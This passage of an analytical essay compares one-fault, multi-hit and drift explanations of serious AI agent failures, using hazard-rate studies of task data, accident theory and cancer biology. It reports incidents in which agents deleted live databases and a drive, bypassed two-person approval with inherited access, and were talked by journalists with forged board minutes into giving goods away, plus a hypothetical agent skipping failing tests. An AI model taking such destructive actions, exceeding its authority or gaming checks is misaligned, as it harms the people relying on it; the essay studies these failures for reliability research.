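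## Two rival views: one fault is enough, or many small ones add up

The multi-hit view has two rivals. On the one-fault view, a single deviation is enough to cause a serious failure, and the others in the run make little difference. On the drift view, many small deviations add up until the system fails, and no single one matters much. Reliability engineers model both kinds of failure. *Extreme shock models* (2010) contrasts models in which one extreme shock makes a system fail with "cumulative" models, in which the effects of successive shocks add up.

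### One fault is enough

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) gave the one-fault view a simple mathematical form. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measured each task's length by how long a human took, and agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. Ord proposed that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the chance of failing in the next minute is always the same.

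If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it should then have a 25% chance with a two-hour task and about a 6% chance with a four-hour task. In general, doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. If *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which Ord calls its half-life, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). An agent with a half-life of one hour has only about a 1.2% chance of failing in any given minute, but over sixty minutes its chance of success falls to a half.

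The constant-hazard model explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not get through two. If it has an even chance of getting through each day, it has only a one in four chance of getting through both. The model also implies that an agent three hours into a task is no more likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. On the multi-hit view, the agent three hours in should be more likely to fail, because it may already have some of the hits.

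The fit was rough but reasonable. The best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. A constant hazard would put the 80% mark at about 19 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours, compared with a predicted 6% or so. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the figures may mix people of different ability. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard of AI agents probably isn't constant either.

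Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence about serious failures. METR's tests recorded whether an agent finished a task, and most unfinished tasks harm nobody. A company can also require approvals and keep backups, so a mistake that makes an agent fail a test task might do no damage in a real deployment.

Irreversible actions are a better argument for the one-fault view, because they can cause serious failures without weeks of accumulated deviations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that, during a routine task, deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. Google's Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

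The database case may have needed more than one fault, though. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing domain names but also allowed it to delete live data. The same command would have failed with a narrower token. On the multi-hit view, the token was a hit present from the start, like the inherited mutation in retinoblastoma, and the deletion was the only other hit needed.

This disagreement is partly about the word "enough". In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) distinguishes a sufficient cause, which inevitably produces its effect if other conditions stay the same, from a necessary cause, without which the accident would not have happened. In the database case, the token and the deletion were both necessary, and the deletion was sufficient given the token. An accident has infinitely many necessary causes, since even a worker's decision not to stay at home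 is a necessary cause of an injury at work. Hopkins recommends concentrating on the causes that somebody can control. Somebody could clearly have controlled the token, so two hits seem to describe the database case better than one. The deleted drive looks more like a single fault, because it is hard to name anything unusual about the set-up.

Testing can leave most of the faults that are dangerous alone in place if there are too many of them. This weakens one reason to expect the remaining failures to come from combinations, which was that engineers tend to find and fix faults that are dangerous alone. Suppose a system has 10,000 different faults, each enough to cause a serious failure and each occurring once in 100 million hours on average. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average. A million hours of testing would reveal about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 would reduce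 the failure rate by only 1%.

Some people who work on AI safety think that rare failures differ in kind, so fixing one does nothing about the rest. On this view, a developer who has fixed all the common problems may have removed little of the total risk. If so, AI has no counterpart to the catalogue of cancer genes, in which studies of new tumour types kept finding the same few frequently mutated genes, or "mountains".

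Rare failures could differ from one another and still each require several faults. Unusual interactions between parts of a system are one reason to expect such variety. A system with 100 parts has about 1.2 billion different sets of six parts, and a failure that requires faults in all six parts of a set is a multi-hit failure. Sceptics reply that having many possible combinations doesn't make any of them likely, and that self-driving car failures look more like one simple mistake, such as taking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding it.

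### Many small faults add up

The drift view comes mainly from studies of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and later worked on the investigation into the 2003 loss of Columbia. She recounts in *System Effects* that NASA had known about the fatal problem for years in both cases. The problem was erosion of the O-rings that seal the booster rockets' joints on Challenger, and debris from the foam insulation on Columbia.

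Engineers saw warning signs that were hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they came to look normal. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was no threat. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, a term that a 1996 book on Challenger made widely known, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The same process could occur with the billing system, since each time it skips the failing test and nothing happens, skipping it looks a little safer.

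Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* calls a similar process "drift into failure". Its example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval reached 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Each extension made sense to the people who approved it, and nobody broke a rule. The airline could immediately measure the time and money an extension saved, but not how much it reduced the safety margin.

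The claim that no single step was decisive is less certain. In 1997 mechanics measured the wear at exactly the permitted limit, then measured again, got a more favourable result, and released the aircraft without replacing any parts. New parts might well have prevented the crash. The recovered screw also showed no sign that it had been adequately greased at the last scheduled interval. Drift explains why these decisions looked normal at the time, but some could still have been decisive.

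Dekker criticises models such as Reason's for identifying the holes in a system's defences without explaining how the holes form. This criticism is compatible with the multi-hit view, because drift could produce each hit.

In its pure form, the drift view also does not easily explain why serious failures are rare. Suppose that a system fails once it has accumulated 100 small deviations of any kind, and that one occurs every ten hours on average. Preventing any one deviation would delay the failure by only about ten hours, as the view requires. But while almost no runs would fail in the first 600 hours, about 95% of failures would occur between roughly 800 and 1,200 hours, and nearly every run that the company let continue for two months would fail. For failures to stay rare, runs must differ greatly in how fast they drift, or one small deviation must make the next more likely, as Vaughan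 and Dekker describe.

Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" often appears alongside the work of Vaughan and Dekker, but it is closer to the multi-hit view. Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that in complex systems two or more failures, perhaps quite small, occasionally interact in ways nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly affects others, the failures can cascade. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant came from four failures, any one of which operators could easily have handled.

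Perrow's earlier essay, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), notes that operators considered each of the small deviations before the accident trivial, and that their significance became clear only in hindsight. But Perrow thinks accidents in which a component simply fails are far more common, and attributes the Challenger disaster to large, avoidable mistakes. One fault may therefore be enough to cause most accidents, even if some of the worst ones in well-defended systems need several.

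### 695 incidents and a vending machine

Wang and colleagues have assembled a large collection of relevant cases for AI systems. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of AI agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 that involved no agent, no failure, or no breakdown between an agent and the people around it. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the collection, so it probably misses more than 200.

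Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. They also recorded the agent's autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each step and high if the agent acted alone between points of human involvement. Three of these kinds of failure bear most directly on the rival views.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
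|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Authority extends beyond its original purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| People see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |

These figures support the drift view less than the word "drift" suggests. Most of the 56 drift incidents involved systems that people used step by step. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within sixteen hours of its release in 2016. Only the 13 high-autonomy incidents are likely to resemble a long-running deployment.

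Failures in which an agent has more authority than its task needs fit the multi-hit view better. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval. It decided to delete and rebuild its working environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The outage probably required both the inherited access and the decision to delete. The one-fault view looks strongest for incidents that left no time to intervene, such as the nine-second deletion.

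The counts don't show which of the three views is better supported. They reflect what journalists and other observers reported, and Wang and colleagues warn that they don't measure how often each kind of failure occurs. The categories also describe what went wrong between people and agents, not how many faults each failure required.

One of the 13 incidents shows how much the interpretation depends on the level of detail. In late 2025, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual slide over three weeks, in which customers repeatedly persuaded the agent to cut prices and give goods away until the business went broke.

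The newspaper's own account, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes sharper turning points. At first the agent kept to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists got access to it. Over more than 140 messages, one of them convinced it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It then cut all prices to zero. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

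After about a week, Anthropic introduced a version with a newer model and a second agent acting as chief executive. For a while the new version refused to lower prices. Then a journalist showed it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. The chief executive eventually accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

This case can be read to fit all three views. The forged minutes look like one fault that was enough. But two agents had to accept them, which makes two hits, though hardly independent ones, since both agents were deceived by the same document. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up, which is closer to drift. Clearing the context may have helped, since the new version started well, but the model and the oversight changed at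 the same time. That change also means that the three weeks contained at least two runs, so the case is weak evidence about a single long run.

### What would separate the three views

Almost any failure can be described as one fault, several or many, depending on who describes it, so stories like this one will not show which view is right. The two views do make different predictions about large numbers of runs.

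| | One fault | Several hits | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as a run goes on | constant | rises as a power of time | very low at first, then rises steeply |
| Decisive deviations | one, usually just before the failure | a few, perhaps long before it | none |
| Effect if deviations make one another likelier | small | many more failures | failures come sooner |

How the risk changes with running time is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be misleading. If some deployments are riskier than others, the risky ones fail first, and the hazard among the rest falls even if each deployment's own hazard is constant. A constant hazard also doesn't rule out several hits, as Yasui and Liu's work on kidney cancer suggested.

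Finding decisive deviations requires comparing failed runs with runs that did not fail. Perrow points out that investigators who find two conditions after an accident blame those conditions, and nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. In the earlier three-hit example, more than 99% of the runs with any given decisive deviation ended without a serious failure. A better test would be to repeat a failed run many times with one deviation removed and count how often it still failed. Researchers have begun to do something similar for individual steps.

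The multi-hit view depends most on whether deviations are independent, as the earlier arithmetic showed. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) discusses one way independence can fail. In some systems, after a large shock that isn't fatal, a smaller shock is enough to cause failure, much as a crack weakens a structure. Similarly, an agent that has talked itself out of one safeguard might need less persuasion to ignore the next.

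The comparison with cancer also depends on selection, the spread of inherited variants because their carriers leave more descendants. A driver mutation helps a cell multiply, but a bad note in a billing system's memory file does not lead to more copies of that system. The multi-hit view could be right about AI failures without selection, but it would then resemble Reason's theory of accidents more than tumour biology. Something closer to selection might occur if agents copied notes between runs and kept the ones that helped them finish sooner, which could include a note to skip a test.

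## Whether the risk of failure rises the longer a system runs

Under the multi-hit model, the hazard should rise during a run, with a Weibull shape parameter roughly equal to the number of hits. A single fault that strikes at random should give a shape parameter of one, which means a constant hazard. Estimates of this parameter for AI agents moved from below one to above one during 2026, although they came from largely the same data.

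### Shapes below one

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's test results, in which a task's length is the time a human needs to complete it. Under this model, an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *k* is the shape and *s* sets the time scale. A shape below one means that the hazard falls over time. Hamilton's estimates of the shape were below one for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and near 0.37 for humans. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter whenever the elapsed time doubles, whereas with three hits it would quadruple.

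In February Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis because this analysis found a shape parameter significantly below one for every model. Most were around 0.6, with little change as models improved over the years. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

The table shows how much the shape matters for an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

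| Shape | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (humans) | 66% | 31% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 74% | 20% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% |
| 3 (three hits) | 99% | almost 0% |

Taken at face value, Hamilton's estimates imply that an agent that gets through its first hour is less likely to fail in its second. This counts against the multi-hit view, at least for ordinary task failures.

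Ord pointed out that the estimates are uncertain. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves' estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Ord had also expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape more like the human one, because its results were very good at the 50% threshold but only average at the 80% threshold. Its estimated shape was instead much like that of other agents, which puzzled Ord, who thought noise might be the cause.

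### Easy and hard tasks

METR compared how often agents succeeded at short tasks and at different, longer tasks, so it did not observe whether the hazard changed within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this comparison cannot establish that the hazard falls, because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 runs on tasks it finds hard and 1,000 on tasks it finds easy. Its chance of failing in each hour is 50% on a hard task and 5% on an easy one, and neither chance changes with time.

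| Hour | Hard runs still going | Easy runs still going | Failures in this hour | Hazard of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 500 | 950 | 298 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 250 | 903 | 170 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 125 | 857 | 105 | 10.7% |

The group's hazard falls by more than half, although no individual run becomes safer. It falls because the hard runs fail first, so easy runs make up a growing share of those that remain. Statisticians call such unobserved differences in risk frailty.

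The same thing happens when each task has only one length, as in METR's data. If half the tasks of each length are hard and half are easy, the agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to these figures has a shape below one. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than any of Hamilton's figures for leading models.

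Zhao also proves a more general result. Suppose a task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by some factor, and these factors have the same distribution at every task length. A fitted shape of 0.6 is then compatible with any true shape of 0.6 or more, including three. A higher true shape only requires tasks to differ more in difficulty. Hamilton's estimates are therefore minimum values for the true shape and do not rule out the multi-hit view.

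Frailty complicates cancer's age curves in the same way. People with a high inherited risk tend to get cancer early, so the rate among those who remain can level off or fall even while each person's risk keeps rising. This might explain part of the decline after about age 70 that Nordling attributed to deaths recorded as senility. Differences between people can also make the overall rate keep rising after some people's risks have leveled off, as in Yasui and Liu's account, where individual risks level off at different ages.

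### Repeated runs of the same task

METR ran many tasks several times with each model, and the results indicate that the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if the tasks are equally hard, but half the time if the agent always completes one half of the tasks and never the other. Nguyen and Fithian found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the about 60% that independent runs would have given.

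Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate the shape *k*. If a task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by *Z*, one run succeeds with probability e^(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), and two runs both succeed with the square of that probability, e^(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Because 2*t*^*k* equals (2^(1/*k*) × *t*)^*k*, two runs both succeed on tasks of one length exactly as often as a single run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This is true for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

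The factor is two if the hazard is constant, but only 1.26 if the shape parameter is three. In the invented example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 57.6% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task. The factor is therefore two, and the method correctly identifies a constant hazard that was not visible in the group's curve.

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. For GPT-5 in the older release, the factor was about 1.2, which implies a shape of about 3.7 (95% interval roughly 2 to 8.5). The next table counts the frontier models whose entire 95% interval was above one. Frontier models here are those that complete half of all tasks of at least 100 minutes.

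| Analysis | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Base analysis | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with an estimated human time | not available | 0 of 6 |

The second row checks for an error that could arise if runs that start together share a technical fault. Such a fault would make their results similar for reasons unrelated to difficulty and raise the estimated shape.

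In the base analysis, the best estimates for frontier models ranged from about 2.2 to 4.1 in the older release and from 1.3 to 2.8 in the newer one. Two, three or four hits would produce these values. None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval wholly below one for any model. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses, independently reached a similar conclusion.

The results for human-timed tasks considerably weaken the case for a rising hazard. Every interval is wider because there are fewer tasks, but the estimates also moved towards a constant hazard. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median shape was about 1.5 in the base analysis, 1.3 for human-timed tasks and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times. Since both subsets gave lower figures than the whole, some of the apparent rise may come from combining two different kinds of task. Errors in the human times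 are another possible explanation, and Zhao could not establish which is right. The data no longer support a falling hazard, and they give moderate support at best for a rising one.

### When long tasks start harder

These estimates describe what happens within a task only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as the whole of a one-hour task, and likewise for other lengths. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, success drops steeply with length, and the estimated shape is too high. No one can detect this problem from METR's results, because each task has only one length and the results record only whether the agent finished. Zhao proves that as long as success falls with length, a model that assumes long tasks begin like short ones will fit such data perfectly, whether or not the assumption is true.

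Zhao therefore tested the assumption on an arithmetic task that can be any length. The AI model gets a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its latest result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. The 24-step version is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 of these problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. In two repeats with new problems, the difference was between 9 and 14 points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

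For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists in the instructions accounted for most of the effect, although they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words). For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, the repeated-run method gave a shape of 5.2 when Zhao applied it to final results alone, while step-by-step records from the 48-step runs gave 3.6.

The assumption can therefore fail in a way that makes the hazard seem to rise faster than it does. Nobody has shown that METR's tasks violate it, and arithmetic chains are very different from software projects. But larger projects often come with longer instructions and more files to read before any work starts, so it would not be surprising if METR's tasks did violate it.

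But some of the rise in the arithmetic task was real. Zhao also compared two points within the same runs, which requires no assumption about tasks of other lengths. If the hazard is constant or falling, the chance of getting 48 steps right should be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. It was lower in every experiment, by about 50 percentage points on average in the first one and by 13 points at the corresponding steps for gpt-oss-20b. So for at least some problems, the risk of error was higher in the second half of a run than in the first.

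### Following runs step by step

The most direct way to measure a hazard is to count how many of the surviving runs fail at each step. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, collected 10,664 step-by-step records from nine models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. On long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises.

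These two figures don't show that the risk of failure rises the longer a system runs, because accuracy would also decline if the risk were constant. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so many of the later steps were wrong because of an earlier mistake. If an agent has a 2% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers, its average accuracy is about 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over steps 21 to 30. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was the one that a constant risk produces.

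One of Mittal's tasks, in which the agent follows a hidden chain of links by inspecting one point after another, gives better evidence that the risk rises. Qwen2.5-72B completed every four-step chain and 87% of the eight-step chains. With a constant hazard, it would then have completed about 76% of the 16-step chains, but it completed only 13%. Between eight and 16 steps, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where a constant hazard predicts 45%. GPT-4o-mini, however, fell from 20% to 7%, slightly better than the predicted 4%. Judging by the percentages, each figure probably comes from only about 15 attempts, and the longer chains may again have been harder from the first step.

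Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) measured a hazard directly in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, using 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting for two. Agents gave in at the first step in 6.2% of runs. After that, an average of less than 1% of the remaining agents gave in at each step.

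The combined hazard starts high and then drops, but the runs differed greatly in risk. The odds of giving in at any step were more than eight times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those acting as an adult. The pattern also varied by model. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small, it had a second peak late in the run. A single hazard curve may not describe AI agents in general.

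The results of the largest study of realistic tasks depend heavily on how one measures length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the standard set-up, average success was 76% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of up to half an hour, 51% on tasks of up to two hours and 52% on longer ones. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts.

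Their calculation treats a long task as roughly four times the length of a short one. If the hazard were constant, Qwen3 30B, which completed 76% of the short tasks, should have completed 33% of the long ones. It completed 22%. But in human time, the longest tasks take at least 24 times as long as the short ones. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the short tasks, so a constant hazard per human minute would predict at most 17% for the longest. It completed 80%. The hazard therefore seems to rise with task length as their calculation measures it, but to fall when length is measured in human time.

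Neither the time a human would need nor the number of tool uses is clearly the right measure of a task's length. Document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool uses, while software tasks that take a human just as long need 15 to 25. Average scores that give credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

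The study also suggests that long tasks may be harder from the start. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as evidence that one error leads to others, but we would also expect it if the beginning of a long task is more difficult, as in Zhao's experiments.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests that most resemble a long-running deployment. Agents worked through several simulated weeks of real news, market data and social media posts. One agent, which had to send a daily digest, worked normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. Other agents chose a poor strategy at the start and kept to it. In a task to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, a run that checked every 12 hours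 scored 5.5, while runs that checked every six hours scored 38.

The missing digests were a late failure, whereas the poor strategies were present almost from the start. Jin and colleagues ran each set-up three to six times, which was too few to estimate a hazard. But they found that differences between repeated runs of the same set-up were the largest source of variation in the strongest models' scores on every task. Zhao's method corrects for differences between tasks, but not for differences between runs of one task. If some runs go wrong at the outset and others don't, the hazard within a task can still seem to fall even when no single run's hazard does.

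### Rising hazards from a single fault

Even a well-measured rise in the hazard would not prove that failures need several hits. In Zhao's arithmetic task, one wrong step is enough to count as a failure, yet the hazard rose within runs, and the shape parameter estimated from the step-by-step records was 3.6. Inferring the number of hits from that parameter would give three or four instead of the correct number, one.

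Even when a single fault is enough to cause failure, the risk can rise the longer a system runs. The later steps may be harder, as when a programmer has to make separately written parts work together at the end of a project. An agent may also become more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones.

A delay between a fault and its visible effect can make the risk of failure appear to rise when it doesn't. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs from the main collection, the earliest fault that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further median of 67% of the run's length. If operators record only the time at which they notice a problem, a failure caused by one early fault looks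 like the result of a risk that grew with time. Stocks's explanation of stomach cancer allowed for a similar delay between the last mutation and the disease.

All these studies are also limited to ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer, an unfinished program or a missed digest. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, no action affected a shared or outside system, so there was little opportunity for serious harm. Ordinary failures often end half of all runs, and their causes may be quite different from those of a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. A single fault could be enough to cause most ordinary failures, even if serious ones require several.

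A few serious failures might be enough to test the prediction. In runs of equal length, about seven out of eight failures should happen in the second half if a failure needs three hits, and about half if it needs only one. The company in the earlier example, with about nine serious failures in 10,000 runs, would expect about eight in the second half with three hits and four or five with one. That might be enough to distinguish three hits from one, but not from two, because with two hits the company would expect about seven.

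Frailty would probably distort this test less than it distorts METR's results. Removing nine failed runs from 10,000 would hardly change the mix of runs that remain, unless a few runs carry nearly all the risk. But the company would need to know when each run last started from a clean state and when each failure began, not just when someone discovered the damage.

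## Whether a few decisive deviations can be told from the harmless ones

We can't tell from failure times how many deviations a failure needed, because the hazard can rise for other reasons. It is more direct to examine failed runs and work out which deviations mattered. Cancer researchers do the same with tumours, and can now estimate how many driver mutations a group of tumours has, though often not which mutations they are. Their main method depends on a feature of DNA that seems to have no equivalent in AI systems.

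### Silent mutations as a baseline

The simplest sign of a driver is recurrence across patients. If a gene is mutated in a large share of tumours, those mutations probably gave the cells a growth advantage. But long genes collect more mutations than short ones, and some stretches of DNA mutate faster than others, so researchers need to know how many mutations each gene would have by chance.

Silent mutations supply that baseline. Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, and each group specifies an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Several groups can specify the same amino acid, so some mutations change a letter without changing the protein. These silent mutations come from the same copying errors and chemical damage as other mutations, but very few affect how a cell grows, so their number shows how fast a gene mutates when growth advantages play no part.

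In a hypothetical example, researchers sequence two genes in 1,000 tumours. In both genes, chance alone would produce three protein-changing mutations for every silent one.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mutations found | 20 | 200 |
| Protein-changing mutations expected by chance | 60 | 600 |
| Protein-changing mutations found | 150 | 600 |
| Ratio of found to expected | 2.5 | 1.0 |
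| Estimated drivers | 90 | 0 |

Gene B has four times as many protein-changing mutations as gene A, so recurrence alone would point to gene B. The ratio, which biologists call dN/dS, points to gene A instead. Gene A has 90 more protein-changing mutations than expected by chance, so about 60% of its 150 are drivers, though the ratio can't show which ones. A ratio below one would mean that cells with protein-changing mutations had tended to die out.

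Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, applied this method to 7,664 tumours of 29 types. They used 192 separate mutation rates, because the chance that a DNA letter mutates depends on its neighbours. They also allowed for differences in mutation rate between genes. To test the effect of this, they shuffled the mutations in 107 melanomas so that no gene could have a real excess. A simpler method that assumed the same rate for every gene still identified 368 genes as drivers, while theirs identified none.

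### About four drivers per tumour

In 689 breast cancers, protein-changing mutations in 369 known cancer genes were 1.95 times as common as chance would predict, so about 49% of them were drivers. Martincorena and colleagues extended the calculation to all genes and estimated that an average tumour has about four drivers among the mutations that replace a single DNA letter. The average ranged from fewer than one in thyroid and testicular cancers to more than ten in endometrial and colorectal cancers. About half of these drivers, or roughly two per tumour, were outside the 369 known cancer genes.

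The same kind of mutation can be a driver in one tissue and a passenger in another. In *PTEN*, a tumour suppressor gene, about 90% of the mutations that swap one amino acid for another were drivers in breast cancer, but in the most common type of lung cancer, such mutations were no more frequent than chance would predict. Similarly, a deviation could be decisive in one deployment and harmless in another that has an extra safeguard.

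Bailey, Tokheim and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive Characterization of Cancer Driver Genes and Mutations*, applied 26 computational tools to 9,423 tumours and listed 299 driver genes, compared with about 140 in 2013. They found 258 systematically and added 41 by hand from earlier studies. Of the 258, 142 were linked to only one type of cancer. Rare drivers remained hard to find because, for a typical cancer type, a gene could be reliably detected only if mutations in it appeared in about 6% more of the tumours than chance would predict.

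Bailey and colleagues also compared their predictions with laboratory experiments in which researchers put individual mutations into two cell lines and measured whether the cells survived and grew better. The experiments confirmed 60% to 85% of the predictions they covered. The highest figure, 39 out of 46, was for mutations that three groups of tools had all picked. Even so, *Classification of driver and passenger mutations in different cancer types* (2026) describes identifying drivers as a key challenge.

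### Passengers with small effects

Some biologists doubt that passengers are neutral. In *Impact of deleterious passenger mutations on cancer progression* (2013), McFarland, Korolev and colleagues simulated tumours in which each driver raised a cell's rate of division by 10% and each damaging passenger lowered it by about 0.1%. At those values, about 95 passengers cancel out one driver. The simulated tumours gathered hundreds of passengers, and some tumours shrank or stayed dormant for long periods. Because these passengers hinder the tumour, they don't support the idea that many small changes add up to cancer.

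In 2017, Martincorena and colleagues found that outside the cancer genes, the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations, adjusted for how often each would arise by chance, was very close to one. They estimated that cells tolerate about 99% of mutations in protein-coding DNA, and that on average fewer than one mutation per tumour had been lost because the cells carrying it died out.

But a ratio near one shows only that cells with passengers survived, and the passengers may still have slowed them down. Tilk, Tkachenko and colleagues (2022), in *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference*, sorted 10,288 tumours by their number of mutations. In tumours with three or fewer, the ratio for passengers was about 0.56, so about 44% of the protein-changing mutations expected by chance were missing. In tumours with more than ten, the ratio was about 0.93.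 Tilk and colleagues argue that damaging passengers persist in these tumours because they spread along with drivers in the same cells. In their model, passengers together reduce a cell's fitness by 46%, but the simulation is deliberately simple. The ratio of 0.56 is based on few mutations, although random samples of the same size from other tumours seldom gave a ratio that low.

Other supposed passengers may help the tumour slightly. In *Passenger mutations in 2500 cancer genomes*, Kumar, Warrell and colleagues (2018) estimated that mutations nobody had classed as drivers together explained about 12.5% of the variation in the cancer traits studied, beyond what known drivers did. They think some of these mutations are weak drivers, which researchers can't detect from recurrence without many more tumours.

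Deviations that seem harmless may each have a slight effect. If each of a hundred deviations multiplied the chance of failure by 1.01, together they would nearly triple it, yet no practical test would detect the effect of any one of them. A failure could therefore have a few decisive deviations and still be partly caused by drift, the accumulation of many slight ones.

### Why AI runs lack a baseline

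In favourable cases, recurrence could distinguish decisive deviations from harmless ones in AI failures. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, each of the three decisive deviations occurs in about 9.5% of runs but in all of the roughly nine runs that fail. An equally common but unrelated harmless deviation would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in all nine. A few failures might therefore be enough to identify the three hits.

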